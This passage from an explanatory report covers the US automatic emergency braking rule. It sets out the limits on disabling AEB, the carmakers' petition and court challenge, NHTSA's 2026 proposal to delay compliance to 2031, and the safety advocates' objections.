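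The standard also restricts what drivers can do about false braking. Carmakers may not provide a switch that turns AEB off, except in police vehicles and a few special modes, such as towing. AEB must also come back on each time the driver starts the car, except in one off-road mode. These rules largely prevent annoyed drivers from leaving AEB off and losing its protection. But a driver whose car brakes for the same bridge every morning will have no simple way to stop it, so limiting false activations becomes more important.

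### The move to 2031

After NHTSA issued the rule, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked it to reopen the proceedings. According to Automotive Fleet, the group argued that the new systems would cause more rear-end collisions. In November 2024, NHTSA made minor corrections to the rule, such as clarifying the warning signals, and denied the other requests in the petitions it had received.

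The rule also faced a challenge in a federal appeals court. By spring 2025, NHTSA was planning to change the testing requirements and extend the deadline by two years, according to the law firm Sidley. On 23 March 2026, the US transport department told the court that it was preparing this proposal, and the case remained on hold, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

NHTSA published its plan on 24 November 2026. Large carmakers would have until September 2031 to comply, instead of September 2029, and small ones until September 2032. The proposal would also clarify how far the test speed may vary and add procedures for checking that AEB can detect its own malfunctions. The announcement mentions no change to the steel plate test, the pass-through test or the 0.25 g limit. Until NHTSA adopts the proposal, the 2029 deadline still applies.

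In 2024, NHTSA described the technology as evolving rapidly. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has since said that it "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency changed its view because 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests at high speed and in low light. Those results support the carmakers' claim that the requirement is hard to meet, but they are not evidence that meeting it would cause more false braking.

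NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year. If that estimate is right and no carmaker meets the standard early, a two-year delay could mean more than 700 additional deaths. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects to the proposal in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the group called the delay unnecessary and found it confounding that the government was speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

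Carmakers and the public have 60 days from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to comment. NHTSA has asked for performance data on false-positive braking, so carmakers with results from shadow mode or live fleets can now submit the rates that were missing from the original dispute.
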